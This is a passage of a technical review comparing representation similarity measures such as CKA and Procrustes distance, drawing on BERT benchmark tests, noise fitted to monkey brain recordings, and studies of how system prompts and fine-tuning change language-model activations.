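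Ding and colleagues replaced the threshold with a rank correlation. They take the most accurate representation in a set as the reference. For every other representation, they compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy. They then calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if a larger distance always goes with a larger difference in accuracy and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They don't expect a correlation of 1, because a measure should also detect differences that a single accuracy score misses.

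| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, BERT | QNLI probe | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer, BERT | SST-2 probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT | SST-2 probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Antonymy stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
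| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, BERT | Numerical stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| **Language average** | | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.544 |
| Seed and layer, image network | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Seed and layer, image network | SVHN probe | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Seed, image network | CIFAR-10C | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

For the image networks, the published averages are 0.303 for Procrustes distance and 0.307 for CKA. But the paper's summary table has two numbers swapped in the CIFAR-10C row. With the value from Ding and colleagues' appendix, CKA's average is 0.312. Projection-weighted CCA has no entries for these networks because CCA fails when layers have more neurons than there are inputs, as they do here.

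The averages are close, and Procrustes distance leads in language because of two rows, deletion and HANS. Without the deletion row, the language averages would be 0.523 and 0.518.

The deletion row covers 14 versions of each of ten BERT models, with between 0 and 767 of the 768 components deleted. Half of the versions have lost at least 650. The figures are averages over layers 8 to 12, and the gap between Procrustes distance and CKA varies a good deal by layer. In layer 10, Procrustes distance scores 0.873 and CKA 0.818. The gap is widest in layer 12, where the scores are 0.932 and 0.766. The study's best-known numbers come from the threshold test, which uses layer 12.

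When the reference is the full layer of one model, each further deletion from that layer lowers both CKA and NBS. Both measures therefore put its 14 versions in the same order, and a rank correlation uses only the order. The whole gap between 0.860 and 0.751 in this row must then come from the 126 representations of the other nine models.

The thresholds show how this happens. A full last layer from another seed supports nearly the same probe accuracy as the reference, so it should be closer to the reference than a version of the reference that has lost 700 components, or 91 per cent. Procrustes distance typically ranks it closer, because 91 per cent is past that measure's threshold of 85 per cent, but CKA typically doesn't, because its threshold is 97 per cent. The ranking removes the need for a cut-off, but which measure does better still depends on the comparison with other seeds.

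### Where CKA is level or ahead

When the layers differ in depth, CKA does slightly better than Procrustes distance. Across all 12 layers of ten BERT models, it led by about 0.015 both with sentiment probes and with probes for QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Projection-weighted CCA came last. Probe accuracy changes a lot with depth and little with the seed, so this test favours measures that respond little to seed differences.

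The image version used 14 layers from each of five ResNet-14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The probes classified photographs into 100 classes or identified digits in pictures of house numbers (SVHN). CKA did slightly better by Spearman correlation, while Procrustes distance did slightly better by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs are in the right order. With 70 representations, these gaps are too small to show convincingly that either measure is better.

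### When the seed changes behaviour

The HANS row covers differences that arose in training, not from deleting components. Ding and colleagues used 100 BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on MNLI. All 100 started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. They did about equally well on ordinary MNLI sentences. HANS contains sentence pairs that mislead models that rely on shared words. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer thanked the judge", though the words are the same. On pairs like this one, where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent.

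All three measures correlated with these differences, even though Ding and colleagues computed the representations on ordinary MNLI sentences and not on HANS. They therefore qualified their assumption about seeds. Some of the distance between two seeds reflects a real difference in behaviour, which a measure that ignored variation between seeds would miss. This also makes the baseline in the deletion test harder to interpret, because a deletion that changes the representation no more than a new seed does may still change the model's behaviour.

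The advantage of Procrustes distance over CKA is concentrated in the later layers:

| Layers of BERT base | Procrustes, average | CKA, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.550 | 0.502 |
| 8 to 12 | 0.553 | 0.405 |
| 12 alone | 0.465 | 0.192 |

CKA did marginally better than Procrustes distance in layers 6 and 7. To see which differences could be due to chance, Ding and colleagues resampled the 100 models 2,000 times. Procrustes distance was clearly better than CKA only in layers 8 to 12. In layer 12, the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 0.13 to 0.36.

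This test compares the measures with differences in the models' behaviour, and the result fits the account of how CKA weights components. After fine-tuning, the largest components of the last layer probably encode the answers to the MNLI task, on which the models mostly agree. If smaller components encode the reliance on shared words, CKA would give it little weight. Ding and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but did not test which components encode the difference.

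### The tests on which every measure fails

The Antonymy and Numerical stress tests contain sentence pairs that depend on opposites or numbers. For these tests, Ding and colleagues trained 100 models of BERT medium, a smaller version of BERT, one for each combination of ten pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds. No measure averaged more than 0.25 on Antonymy or 0.13 on Numerical. CKA's lead on Numerical comes largely from layers 6 and 7, where it reaches about 0.25, and two layers out of eight are too few to support a strong conclusion. The usual significance tests don't resolve this, because they assume the models are independent and many of these share a pretraining seed.

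The results on images were weaker still. The accuracy of a hundred ResNet-14 networks had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 photographs, but varied much more on CIFAR-10C, which adds 19 kinds of corruption such as noise and blur. Across the corruptions, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.17 for Procrustes distance and from −0.15 to 0.16 for CKA, so weighting small components more evenly did not help here.

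Ding and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the failure on language. Accuracy varied less than it did on HANS, which left less for a measure to detect, and variation from pretraining and fine-tuning together may be harder to account for than variation from fine-tuning alone. They released their code as *sim_metric*, with precomputed activations, distances and accuracy scores, so that others could try new measures on the same models.

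*From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) applied a variant of CKA that combines several layers of each network before comparing them to the two language stress tests. This variant reached a Spearman correlation of 0.41 on Antonymy and 0.20 on Numerical. (The paper's table swaps the Spearman and Kendall headings.) Both correlations are well above the layer averages for the older measures, so part of the failure may come from comparing one layer at a time. But plain CKA on layer 6 alone reaches 0.26 on Numerical, higher than the combined score, although nobody could have known in advance to pick that layer.

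## Synthetic data fitted to brain recordings

Whereas Ding and colleagues removed components from a full representation, Cloos and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until its score on a similarity measure was almost as high as if it were identical to recordings from a monkey's brain. As the score rose, they measured how much task information and how many of the recordings' components the noise had captured. On one dataset, CKA came close to 1 while the fitted noise still carried less information about the monkey's task than the recordings. Noise fitted with Procrustes distance captured the smaller components at much lower scores than noise fitted with CKA. CKA therefore overstates the similarity here, judged by both decodable information and the number of components captured.

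### How the fitting works

Because the similarity measures are differentiable, one can calculate the gradient, which is the combination of small changes to a matrix's entries that raises the score fastest. Cloos and colleagues took a recording X and filled a matrix Y of the same shape with Gaussian random numbers. They then moved Y step by step along the gradient with Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train neural networks, and stopped once the score reached a fixed threshold near 1. The procedure optimises only the similarity score, so Y comes to encode task information only if resembling X in that respect raises the score.

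The recordings were the same five sets on which Cloos and colleagues tested their formulas for replacing a component:

| Recordings | Brain area | Variable to decode | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mante 2013 | prefrontal cortex | context (colour or motion) | 72 conditions × 15 time steps |
| Siegel 2015 | frontal eye field | context (colour or motion) | 42 conditions × 11 time steps |
| Hatsopoulos 2007 | primary motor cortex | direction of reach, out of 8 | 391 trials × 10 time steps |
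| Majaj 2015 | inferior temporal cortex | object category, out of 8 | 3,200 trials |
| Freeman 2013 | early visual areas | texture or noise | 135 trials × 2 time steps |

In the first two experiments, a cue told the monkey whether to report the colour or the direction of motion of some moving dots. The context is the feature the cue asked for. Activity in these areas also varies with the dots themselves, the monkey's choice and the time since the dots appeared, so the context need not lie in the largest components.

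As Y changed, Cloos and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to read the task variable from Y and tested it on held-out data. They also tracked how well linear regression on the columns of Y predicted the inputs' positions along each principal component of X. They measured this with R², the share of the component's variance that Y can predict.

This R² starts above zero because the Siegel recordings have 462 rows and 278 columns. With that many columns, even pure noise should explain about 60 per cent of the variance in any component. To account for this, Cloos and colleagues counted a component as captured once its R² had risen halfway from its starting value to its maximum.

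### No common threshold for a good score

Cloos and colleagues asked what score the synthetic data needed before a classifier could extract 90 per cent of the task information present in the recordings. On the Mante data, the required score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. Some of that range is due to scale, because the six included both raw and angular scores. Comparing datasets under a single measure avoids this problem. For angular Procrustes, the required score was about 0.5 on the Mante data and about 0.8 on the Siegel data, equivalent to an NBS of 0.71 and 0.95.

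On the Siegel data, a classifier decoded the context less accurately from the synthetic data than from the recordings, even as CKA approached 1.

Cloos and colleagues suspected that CKA depended on the top few components. When they decoded the task variables from the recordings using only the largest components, they needed at least several to recover all the information. The running example shows how a dataset could score near 1 without some of that information. A dataset that contains only the first of the four components can reach a CKA of 0.998, by the deletion formulas in the previous section, so an optimiser with a stopping threshold of 0.98 could stop there. To reach an NBS of 0.98, it would need at least three of the four, including the second, because NBS can't exceed 0.975 without that one. If the context were in the second component, only the dataset fitted under NBS would be sure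 to contain some trace of it.

Like CKA, ordinary linear regression, scored by how well Y predicts X, failed on the Siegel data. Its score approached 1 although the synthetic data did not match the recordings' accuracy. This is less surprising because noise already reaches 60 per cent at the outset. Cross-validation and a penalty on large weights did not reliably fix the problem, since at some penalty strengths the synthetic data still fell short of the recordings' accuracy at the highest scores.

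Some of the fitted datasets encoded the task variable better than the recordings did. Fitting may remove noise, and Cloos and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting the smallest components from the Mante recordings. Decoding accuracy rose slightly, but not to the level of synthetic data with an angular Procrustes score of 0.9. Decoding accuracy is an imperfect measure of how faithfully Y reproduces X, because a perfect copy would only match the accuracy of the recordings.

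### The order in which components appear

Cloos and colleagues fitted synthetic data to a simple reference dataset with only two components, modelled on the Mante recordings. Under either measure, the synthetic data captured the first component early. It captured the second at a moderate angular Procrustes score but only at a very high CKA score. They then changed the variance of the second component. When the two variances were equal, the synthetic data captured both components together under either measure. As the second component's variance shrank, data fitted using CKA captured it later and later, while data fitted using Procrustes still captured it effectively.

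The real recordings showed the same pattern. On the Mante data, for instance, a component with about a hundredth of the variance appeared at a much lower score under angular Procrustes than under CKA. The arccosine explains only part of this gap. Small components also appeared at lower scores under angular CKA than under raw CKA, but in the two-component case, the second component still appeared only at high angular CKA scores.

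Cloos and colleagues then replaced the recordings with Gaussian random numbers that had the same spectrum, and each component appeared at almost the same score as before. This suggests that the order in which components appear depends on the spectrum and hardly at all on anything specific to brains. An artificial network layer with a similarly uneven spectrum should give similar curves, though the study did not fit noise to one.

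### Whether one score implies the other

To find which combinations of scores are possible, Cloos and colleagues fitted two scores at once instead of one. They chose a target for each score, such as a high CKA and a low angular Procrustes score, and adjusted Y to minimise the sum of the two errors. They repeated this over a grid of targets and recorded the pairs of scores Y had during each optimisation. The area these pairs covered approximates the set of possible combinations for one reference dataset, the Siegel recordings.

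When the angular Procrustes score was high, CKA was always high too, but CKA could be high when the Procrustes score was much lower. As a check, the method was also run on CKA and the form of representational similarity analysis that Williams proved equivalent to CKA, and the results confirmed the equivalence.

*Contravariance Theory* seems to contradict half of this result, because it includes a lemma that a CKA close enough to 1 guarantees a small Procrustes error. The lemma's constants show how both can be true.

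The proof starts by rescaling X so that its kernel matrix has the same Frobenius norm as Y's. By the Powers–Størmer inequality, the squared distance left after the best rotation is then at most the nuclear norm of the difference between the two kernel matrices. If this difference has rank r, its nuclear norm is at most √r times its Frobenius norm, which equals √(2(1 − CKA)) times the Frobenius norm of Y's kernel matrix.

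*Contravariance Theory* states the result for activations in their original units. Dividing by the total variance of Y puts it on the scale used here. If both representations have the same participation ratio, PR, then

(Procrustes distance)² ≤ √(2r(1 − CKA) / PR)

So the guarantee weakens as the difference between the kernels spreads over more dimensions, and it strengthens as the variance spreads over more components. Here is how it performs on some of the replacements from earlier sections, with one addition:

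| What noise replaces | r | CKA | Limit on squared distance | Actual squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2 per cent component of the running example | 2 | 0.9995 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The 5 per cent component | 2 | 0.997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All three small components | 6 | 0.995 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Half the variance, in 50 equal components | 100 | 0.980 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the variance, in 500 equal components | 1,000 | 0.998 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

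(In the last two rows, a single untouched component holds the other half of the variance.)

In four of the five rows the actual distance equals the limit, so the lemma is about as strong as it could be. However, it doesn't give a CKA threshold that works for every spectrum. If noise replaces half the variance, spread evenly over m components, CKA is m/(m + 1), which approaches 1 as m grows, while NBS stays at 0.5. The second and last rows of the table have nearly the same CKA, 0.997 and 0.998, but their squared distances differ by a factor of ten.

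For the Siegel recordings, a good angular Procrustes score was about 0.8, or a squared distance of 0.098. With 462 centred rows, r can be as high as 461. If the participation ratio is 10, a figure chosen only for illustration, the lemma guarantees a score of 0.8 for any form of difference only when CKA is at least about 0.9999. Below about 0.96 it guarantees nothing, because its limit on the squared distance exceeds 2, the largest possible value. The joint fits found high CKA with low Procrustes scores in a range where the lemma constrains the Procrustes score only weakly.

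A lower CKA is sufficient if the kernels are known to differ in only a few dimensions. With r = 2 and the same participation ratio, a CKA of 0.976 would be enough. But r can't be determined from CKA alone. A researcher has to calculate it from the two kernel matrices, and calculating the Procrustes distance directly is no harder.

*Contravariance Theory* also gives a faster rate for representations of fixed rank whose nonzero eigenvalues stay above some minimum. The Procrustes distance then shrinks in proportion to √(1 − CKA), not to its square root. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022), a paper on control theory that needs the same matrix bounds, likewise finds a slow rate that always holds and a faster one that fails when the smallest singular value is zero. But the fast rate hides the spectrum in its constant. If component k turns slightly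 towards noise, with the variances summing to 1, the squared Procrustes distance is roughly

(1 − CKA) × Σλ² / λₖ

In the running example, the factor Σλ²/λₖ is 0.9 for the largest component and 41 for the smallest. The same drop in CKA can therefore correspond to a squared distance about 45 times larger when the change is in the smallest component than when it is in the largest.

There is a simpler guarantee that needs neither r nor a minimum eigenvalue. *PRISM* (2026), which derives a risk bound for representations that drift, compares NBS with a version that uses the Frobenius norm of XᵀY where NBS uses the nuclear norm. The Frobenius version can never be larger, and its square differs from CKA only in the denominator. Writing that difference in terms of the participation ratio, again the same for both representations, gives

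NBS ≥ √(CKA / PR)

A CKA of 0.99 guarantees an NBS of at least about 0.90 when the participation ratio is 1.2, as in the running example, but only 0.31 when it is 10. The two cases above in which noise replaces half the variance lie exactly on this lower bound. NBS can fall further while CKA stays high when the variance is spread over many components, even though an uneven spectrum makes the small components easy to overlook.

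### The reverse implication

The joint fits also suggested that CKA must be high whenever Procrustes similarity is high. Harvey and colleagues say their 2024 results on decodable information formalise this observation. Their theorem bounds the distance between the kernel matrices. Applying it to CKA requires another step, because CKA depends on that distance relative to the kernels' Frobenius norms, and a kernel with many equal components has a small norm.

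Combining their theorem with the geometry of a cosine gives a floor for CKA:

CKA ≥ √(1 − 2(1 − NBS²) × PR)

where PR belongs to either of the two representations. For the running example, an angular Procrustes score of 0.8 (an NBS of 0.95) forces CKA to be at least 0.87. For a participation ratio of 10, the expression under the root is negative and the floor disappears.

The implication can fail. Let X have 1,000 equal components, and let Y be a copy of X plus one new component that makes up a tenth of Y's variance. NBS is 0.95 because the copy of X accounts for the other nine tenths. CKA is only 0.27 because the new component dominates Y's kernel matrix, which is far too low given how much variance X and Y share.

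*Contravariance Theory* gives a related example of two networks that compute exactly the same function. One contains M copies of a first feature and one copy of a second, and the other has these numbers reversed. CKA between them is 2M/(M² + 1), which tends to zero as M grows, and NBS is 2√M/(M + 1). With ten copies, CKA falls to 0.20 but NBS only to 0.57.

Cloos and colleagues limit their one-way result to the dataset they tested. That limit matters because, as these examples show, whether either score implies the other depends on the spectra and on how many dimensions the difference occupies.

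### From similarity scores to linear readouts

CKA measures how well linear readouts agree on average over many tasks. The derivation by Harvey and colleagues helps explain how that average could be so high on the Siegel data while performance on one task, reading out context, was poor.

Suppose the target z assigns a number to each input, for example +1 for trials in the colour context and −1 for trials in the motion context. Harvey and colleagues choose each readout's weights to maximize its overlap with the target minus a penalty on large weights. The best readouts from X and Y are then XXᵀz and YYᵀz, up to a constant factor.

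The inner product of these two readouts measures how well the representations agree on that task. Harvey and colleagues average it over random tasks whose target values are uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance, so the tasks favour no particular grouping of the inputs. This average is the inner product of the two kernel matrices, and scaling it to lie between 0 and 1 gives linear CKA.

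This average gives more weight to tasks with strong readouts. If a target lies entirely along component k, the length of its readout is proportional to λₖ. In the running example, a task that depends on the first component has a readout 45 times as long as one that depends on the last. If we replace the last component with noise, the two representations' readouts for the task that depends on it are unrelated, but CKA is still 0.9995 because that task contributed almost nothing to the average.

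The choice of penalty causes this. If the penalty applies to the size of the readout instead of the weights, the same calculation gives a form of CCA, which treats all components alike. Ridge regression, which penalises the weights while fitting the target, is the usual compromise between the two.

For Procrustes distance, Harvey and colleagues proved bounds in both directions. Scale X and Y to unit size, let D² be the average squared distance between the two readouts, and let R be the participation ratio of the difference between the kernel matrices. D is then the kernel distance from the section on single components, where the upper bound on Procrustes distance appeared. The new half is

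D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴) / R

where P is the Procrustes distance. How much a small D reveals depends on R, which is never below 2. When R is 2, two representations with nothing in common have a D of about 1.4. When R is 100, even such a pair can be no more than 0.2 apart. A small average distance between readouts may then mean that the representations agree or merely that their variance is thinly spread. (CKA corrects for overall kernel size, so it would be 0 for a pair with nothing in common.)

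R also tightens the upper bound given by the lemma in *Contravariance Theory*. Both proofs use the same inequality, but Harvey and colleagues use the participation ratio R of the kernel difference, which never exceeds the rank r used in the lemma. For the three small components of the running example, replacing r = 6 with R = 5.3 lowers the bound from 0.21 to the actual value of 0.20. Harvey and colleagues also generated random pairs of 50-by-50 kernel matrices in five ways and plotted the two distances, which stayed within the bounds.

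A high Procrustes score does not guarantee that the information needed for a particular task is preserved. If noise replaces the 2 per cent component, the squared Procrustes distance is only 0.04, but any information found solely in that component is lost. The theorems also concern regression readouts with a penalty on the weights, whereas Cloos and colleagues trained classifiers, which can amplify a weak signal if it is clean. The theorems help to explain the Siegel result but do not predict its size.

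### How much depends on the optimiser

Some of Cloos and colleagues' findings depend more on the fitting method than others. A single synthetic dataset with a CKA near 1 and poor decoding of context is enough to show that a high CKA doesn't guarantee that information about context is present, regardless of how the dataset was produced. The claim that high Procrustes similarity implies high CKA is weaker, because it relies on the optimiser's failure to find an exception. A region that Y never reached may be impossible, or it may just be hard to reach from random noise.

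The order in which components appear also depends on the optimiser as well as the measure, as Cloos and colleagues acknowledge. A short calculation, not from their paper, shows how. Part of each score's gradient comes from its numerator and strengthens component k in Y. For CKA, the size of this part is proportional to λₖ multiplied by the amount of that component already in Y. For NBS, it is proportional to √λₖ whatever Y contains. So CKA's gradient favours large components at first and then those that have already grown, and it would never introduce a component that was absent from Y.

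In the running example, if the noise contains equal amounts of the largest and smallest components, the initial pull on the largest is 45 times the pull on the smallest under CKA and 6.7 times under NBS. These ratios describe plain gradient ascent. Adam rescales the step for each matrix entry, which changes how fast each component is acquired in ways that are hard to work out. A different optimiser might have acquired the small components sooner under CKA, but they would still have added very little to the CKA score.

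Fitted noise also differs from a trained network. Training on a task may link large and small components, so that a network that acquires the few largest also acquires the rest. A high CKA would then be better evidence of shared task information for trained networks than it is for fitted noise.

Cloos and colleagues compared the Mante and Siegel recordings with trained recurrent networks, which process inputs over time. They trained three architectures, each with three activation functions, on simplified versions of the two tasks. Which networks were most like the recordings depended on the similarity measure, and so did whether the networks beat two baselines. The first baseline is the similarity between separate groups of neurons from the same recordings. The second is the similarity between the recordings and a version averaged over all conditions, which keeps each neuron's typical time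 course but removes every difference between the colour and motion contexts. A network that scores below this second baseline is, by that measure, less similar to the recordings than data from which the context cannot be decoded.

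## System prompts and fine-tuning in language models

When researchers compare a language model with a slightly altered version of itself, most CKA scores are close to 1, so the conclusions depend on small differences between high scores. Usama and Chang found that many layers kept a CKA near 1 after they added a system prompt, yet a probe could identify the type of prompt from the change in those layers' activations. A high CKA therefore doesn't rule out a change that carries decodable information about the prompt. Procrustes distance would probably have led to the same conclusion, because it agreed almost perfectly with CKA in this study.

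### Twenty prompts and a cut-off

Usama and Chang ran 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 100 general queries. They gave each model every query once without a system prompt and once with each of 20 system prompts, four in each of five categories. Minimal prompts contained little more than "You are an AI", persona prompts assigned a character, format prompts fixed the form of the answer, and domain prompts named a profession. Three of the safety prompts called for caution or refusals, while the fourth stated that the model had no restrictions.

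For each query and layer, they computed CKA between the activations with and without the prompt. The rows of each activation matrix are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a single query. They then averaged each layer's 100 scores and counted the layer as changed if the average was below 0.95.

| Prompt category | Share of layers changed, in per cent |
|---|---|
| Persona | 50.3 ± 19.5 |
| Format | 44.5 ± 14.2 |
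| Domain | 26.2 ± 24.5 |
| Safety | 7.3 ± 9.2 |
| Minimal | 4.9 ± 9.7 |

(These are means and standard deviations over the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.)

Safety prompts did not differ significantly from minimal ones. Persona prompts also changed more layers than safety prompts in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, persona prompts changed 81.5 per cent of the layers and safety prompts changed 9.1 per cent. Prompt length does not explain this difference, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average.

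To justify the 0.95 cut-off, Usama and Chang computed a split-half baseline, which compares halves of the data under the same prompt and averaged 0.997 ± 0.003. They put the cut-off about 300 standard deviations below this baseline. The printed figures give about 16, which is still enough to rule out chance variation between halves.

However, the baseline measures only how much CKA varies when the prompt stays the same, not how much a layer can change before CKA falls to 0.95. In the running example, with variances of 90, 5, 3 and 2 per cent, replacing the three smaller components with noise leaves CKA at 0.995. That is within one standard deviation of the baseline's mean, so this test would not distinguish a layer that had lost three of its four components from one whose prompt had not changed.

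The share of layers counted as changed also depends on the cut-off. In the most affected model, 54.5 per cent of layers count as changed at a cut-off of 0.90, 68.8 per cent at 0.95 and 81.8 per cent at 0.99. The order of the models hardly varies between cut-offs, so the shares are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how many layers a prompt leaves unchanged.

### What the probe detects

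For the probe, Usama and Chang subtracted the activations without a prompt from those with one. At each layer they trained a classifier to identify the prompt's category from this difference, using 1,900 examples (100 queries under each of 19 prompts). Mean accuracy across layers was 97.8 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for chance, and accuracy was at least 85 per cent at every layer. CKA ranged from 0.88 to 1.0 over the same layers.

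Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode the prompt at every layer, but that the prompt reorganises activations at only some layers. In their interpretation, a model encodes a safety prompt without the prompt having a deep effect on it.

The probe's success is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. No classifier could work if the prompts had no effect on a layer, because every difference would be zero, but even a tiny consistent difference is enough, because large weights can compensate for small inputs. Each prompt also appears 100 times in the data. Unless the test data contain only prompts that are absent from the training data, the classifier can succeed by recognising 19 individual prompts, without learning anything that the prompts in a category share. The result shows that a classifier can detect a change even when CKA is near 1, but not that the change is large or that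 later layers use it.

The choice of queries may also explain why the safety prompts changed the representations so little. The 100 queries covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. Such queries rarely call for a refusal, so the safety prompts may rarely have applied. Queries that the safety prompts were written for might have produced lower scores.

### Constant shifts

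A change can be large and easy for a probe to detect but have no effect on CKA or Procrustes distance. Suppose a system prompt adds the same vector c to the activations of every token in a query. Centring removes c, so the centred matrices with and without the prompt are identical. CKA is then 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0, however large c is. The probe can still detect the change because its input is the difference between the activations before centring, which includes c.

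This could explain why the probe works where CKA is near 1, but Usama and Chang do not test it. They centre the matrix for each query separately, so CKA does not detect a shift that is the same for all tokens in a query, even if the shift differs from one query to the next. Measuring how much of each difference is common to all the tokens in a query would show whether the explanation is right.

Another of their results is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it. As a control, they flattened each of the two activation matrices into one long vector and computed the cosine similarity between the vectors, which had a correlation of only 0.03 with CKA. If the matrices were not centred, a constant shift would change this cosine, but so would a rotation, and a few very large activations could dominate it.

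There is better evidence that constant shifts occur after fine-tuning and affect behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in a middle layer's activations at each of the first five token positions. Translating these averages into words often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. Adding the average difference to a model's activations made its answers resemble the fine-tuning data.

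The study did not compute CKA, but centring a matrix with one row per text, all taken from the same position, would remove this average difference. A researcher who relied on CKA or Procrustes distance would then miss the clearest trace of the fine-tuning. The difference may matter less after broader training, since mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of it.

Ignoring rotations is also harder to justify within one model. The usual argument for it applies to networks trained from different seeds, but adding a system prompt doesn't change the weights, and each neuron keeps its role. If a prompt rotated a layer's activations, the next layer would compute something different, but CKA and Procrustes distance would not change. The plain distance between the two activation matrices is informative here, although it means little for separately trained networks.

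### Why small perturbations barely lower CKA

CKA drops by at most about 2‖E‖²_F / ‖XᵀX‖_F when Y = X + E and E is small (Usama and Chang, Proposition 1, quoted in the section on single components).

The proof compares CKA's numerator and denominator. Write A for XᵀX and C for EᵀX, and let ⟨A, C⟩ be the sum of the products of their matching entries. The numerator is

‖A + C‖²_F = ‖A‖²_F + 2⟨A, C⟩ + ‖C‖²_F

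The denominator is ‖A‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F, where YᵀY = A + C + Cᵀ + EᵀE. Because A is symmetric, C and Cᵀ have the same inner product with it, so the denominator is also ‖A‖²_F + 2⟨A, C⟩ to first order. The first-order terms cancel in the ratio, leaving a remainder proportional to the square of E.

The constant of 2 is easier to derive from the angle θ between the two kernel matrices. To first order, the kernel matrix changes by XEᵀ + EXᵀ, which has a Frobenius norm of at most 2σ₁‖E‖_F, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of X. Dividing by ‖XXᵀ‖_F gives a limit on θ. Since 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, the drop in CKA is at most 2σ₁²‖E‖²_F / ‖XXᵀ‖²_F. The stated bound follows because σ₁² is never larger than ‖XXᵀ‖_F. (The printed proof uses ‖X‖_F instead of σ₁, which is too large to give the constant of 2.)

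Like CKA, NBS falls with the square of a small change. Usama and Chang tested whether CKA follows the size of a perturbation in practice by measuring that size, ‖E‖_F, directly at each model's middle layer. Within each of the 14 smaller models, the rank correlation between ‖E‖_F and the share of layers changed ranged from 0.71 to 0.95.

Squaring distorts comparisons that use a cut-off. If a persona prompt lowers a layer's CKA to 0.90, a change half as large in the same directions lowers it only to about 0.975, so the layer counts as unchanged. The shares of 50.3 and 7.3 per cent therefore don't mean that persona prompts change the activations seven times as much as safety prompts.

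The effect of a change on CKA also depends on which component changes. In the running example, CKA drops to 0.95 when the largest component gains noise equal to 5 per cent of the total variance. For the same drop, the smallest component must gain noise equal to 28 per cent of the total variance, or 14 times the component's own variance. NBS is 0.98 in the first case and 0.88 in the second.

Because the term is squared, E and −E also lower CKA by the same amount to leading order. Usama and Chang plotted CKA layer by layer for the three restrictive safety prompts and for the prompt that lifted all restrictions. The two profiles had a mean correlation of 0.997, and they concluded that both kinds of prompt engage the same computational pathways. But two prompts that pushed the activations in opposite directions would also produce matching profiles. The correlation shows that the prompts affect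 the same layers to a similar degree, but not that they have the same effect there. Comparing the two sets of activations with each other would help to test that.

### The case for CKA

Usama and Chang checked their results with Procrustes distance and found a correlation of 0.992 between it and CKA. This is strong evidence that the choice of measure made little difference to the main ranking. Reversals like those in earlier sections, where CKA and NBS put two changes in opposite orders, can't have been common among the larger changes in this study. Persona and format prompts would almost certainly have ranked highest under Procrustes distance too.

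The correlation does not show that the measures are equally sensitive, because multiplying one set of scores by a positive constant leaves a correlation unchanged. Suppose every prompt added a little noise to the 2 per cent component of the running example, some prompts more than others. CKA would drop by about a twentieth as much as NBS for every prompt. The two would correlate almost perfectly, but applying the same cut-off to both, such as 0.95, would give very different results.

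An ordinary correlation also depends mostly on the largest differences. In the layers that counted as changed, CKA fell by between 0.05 and 0.40, while most scores for safety and minimal prompts stayed close to 1. The two measures could rank those high-scoring cases differently without lowering the overall correlation much. Both measures also centre the data, so their agreement is no evidence against a constant shift.

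*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) also found that the two measures agree closely. It used both Procrustes distance and 1 − CKA to measure how much fine-tuning changed a model at seven depths, then fitted a line to each set of seven values. In 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training methods, both lines sloped upwards, meaning that layers nearer the output changed more, and in the other run both sloped slightly downwards. CKA is therefore adequate for testing whether change increases with depth. It is less suitable for describing how concentrated the change is, because doubling how far a layer moves roughly doubles its Procrustes distance but quadruples its 1 − CKA.

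Model behaviour also provides evidence that low CKA scores are meaningful. Usama and Chang ran models with a system prompt but replaced the activations at certain layers with those recorded without one. They measured the fraction of output lines that looked like code across ten programming questions. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing activations at the five layers with the lowest CKA changed this fraction more than replacing them at the five with the highest. In the three largest models, the change was more than 0.42 for the low-scoring layers and less than 0.03 for the high-scoring ones.

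The layers selected using CKA carry much of a prompt's effect on whether a model writes code. The experiment can't show whether high-scoring layers carry the effect of a safety prompt, because it measured the fraction of code in an answer, which has little to do with safety.

### Fine-tuning and merging

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared four models before and after fine-tuning. They took a CKA of 1 to mean that fine-tuning had left a layer unchanged, but CKA can also equal 1 when a layer's representations have been shifted by a constant, rotated or uniformly rescaled. Their finding that the largest changes occur in roughly the last tenth of the layers does not depend on this interpretation.

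Li and colleagues also estimated how much each connection in the fine-tuned models contributed to correct answers. The layers with the most important connections were often not the ones that had changed most. A layer can be essential to a task before and after fine-tuning without changing, so this isn't a failure of CKA, but a high CKA score is no reason to think a layer is unimportant.

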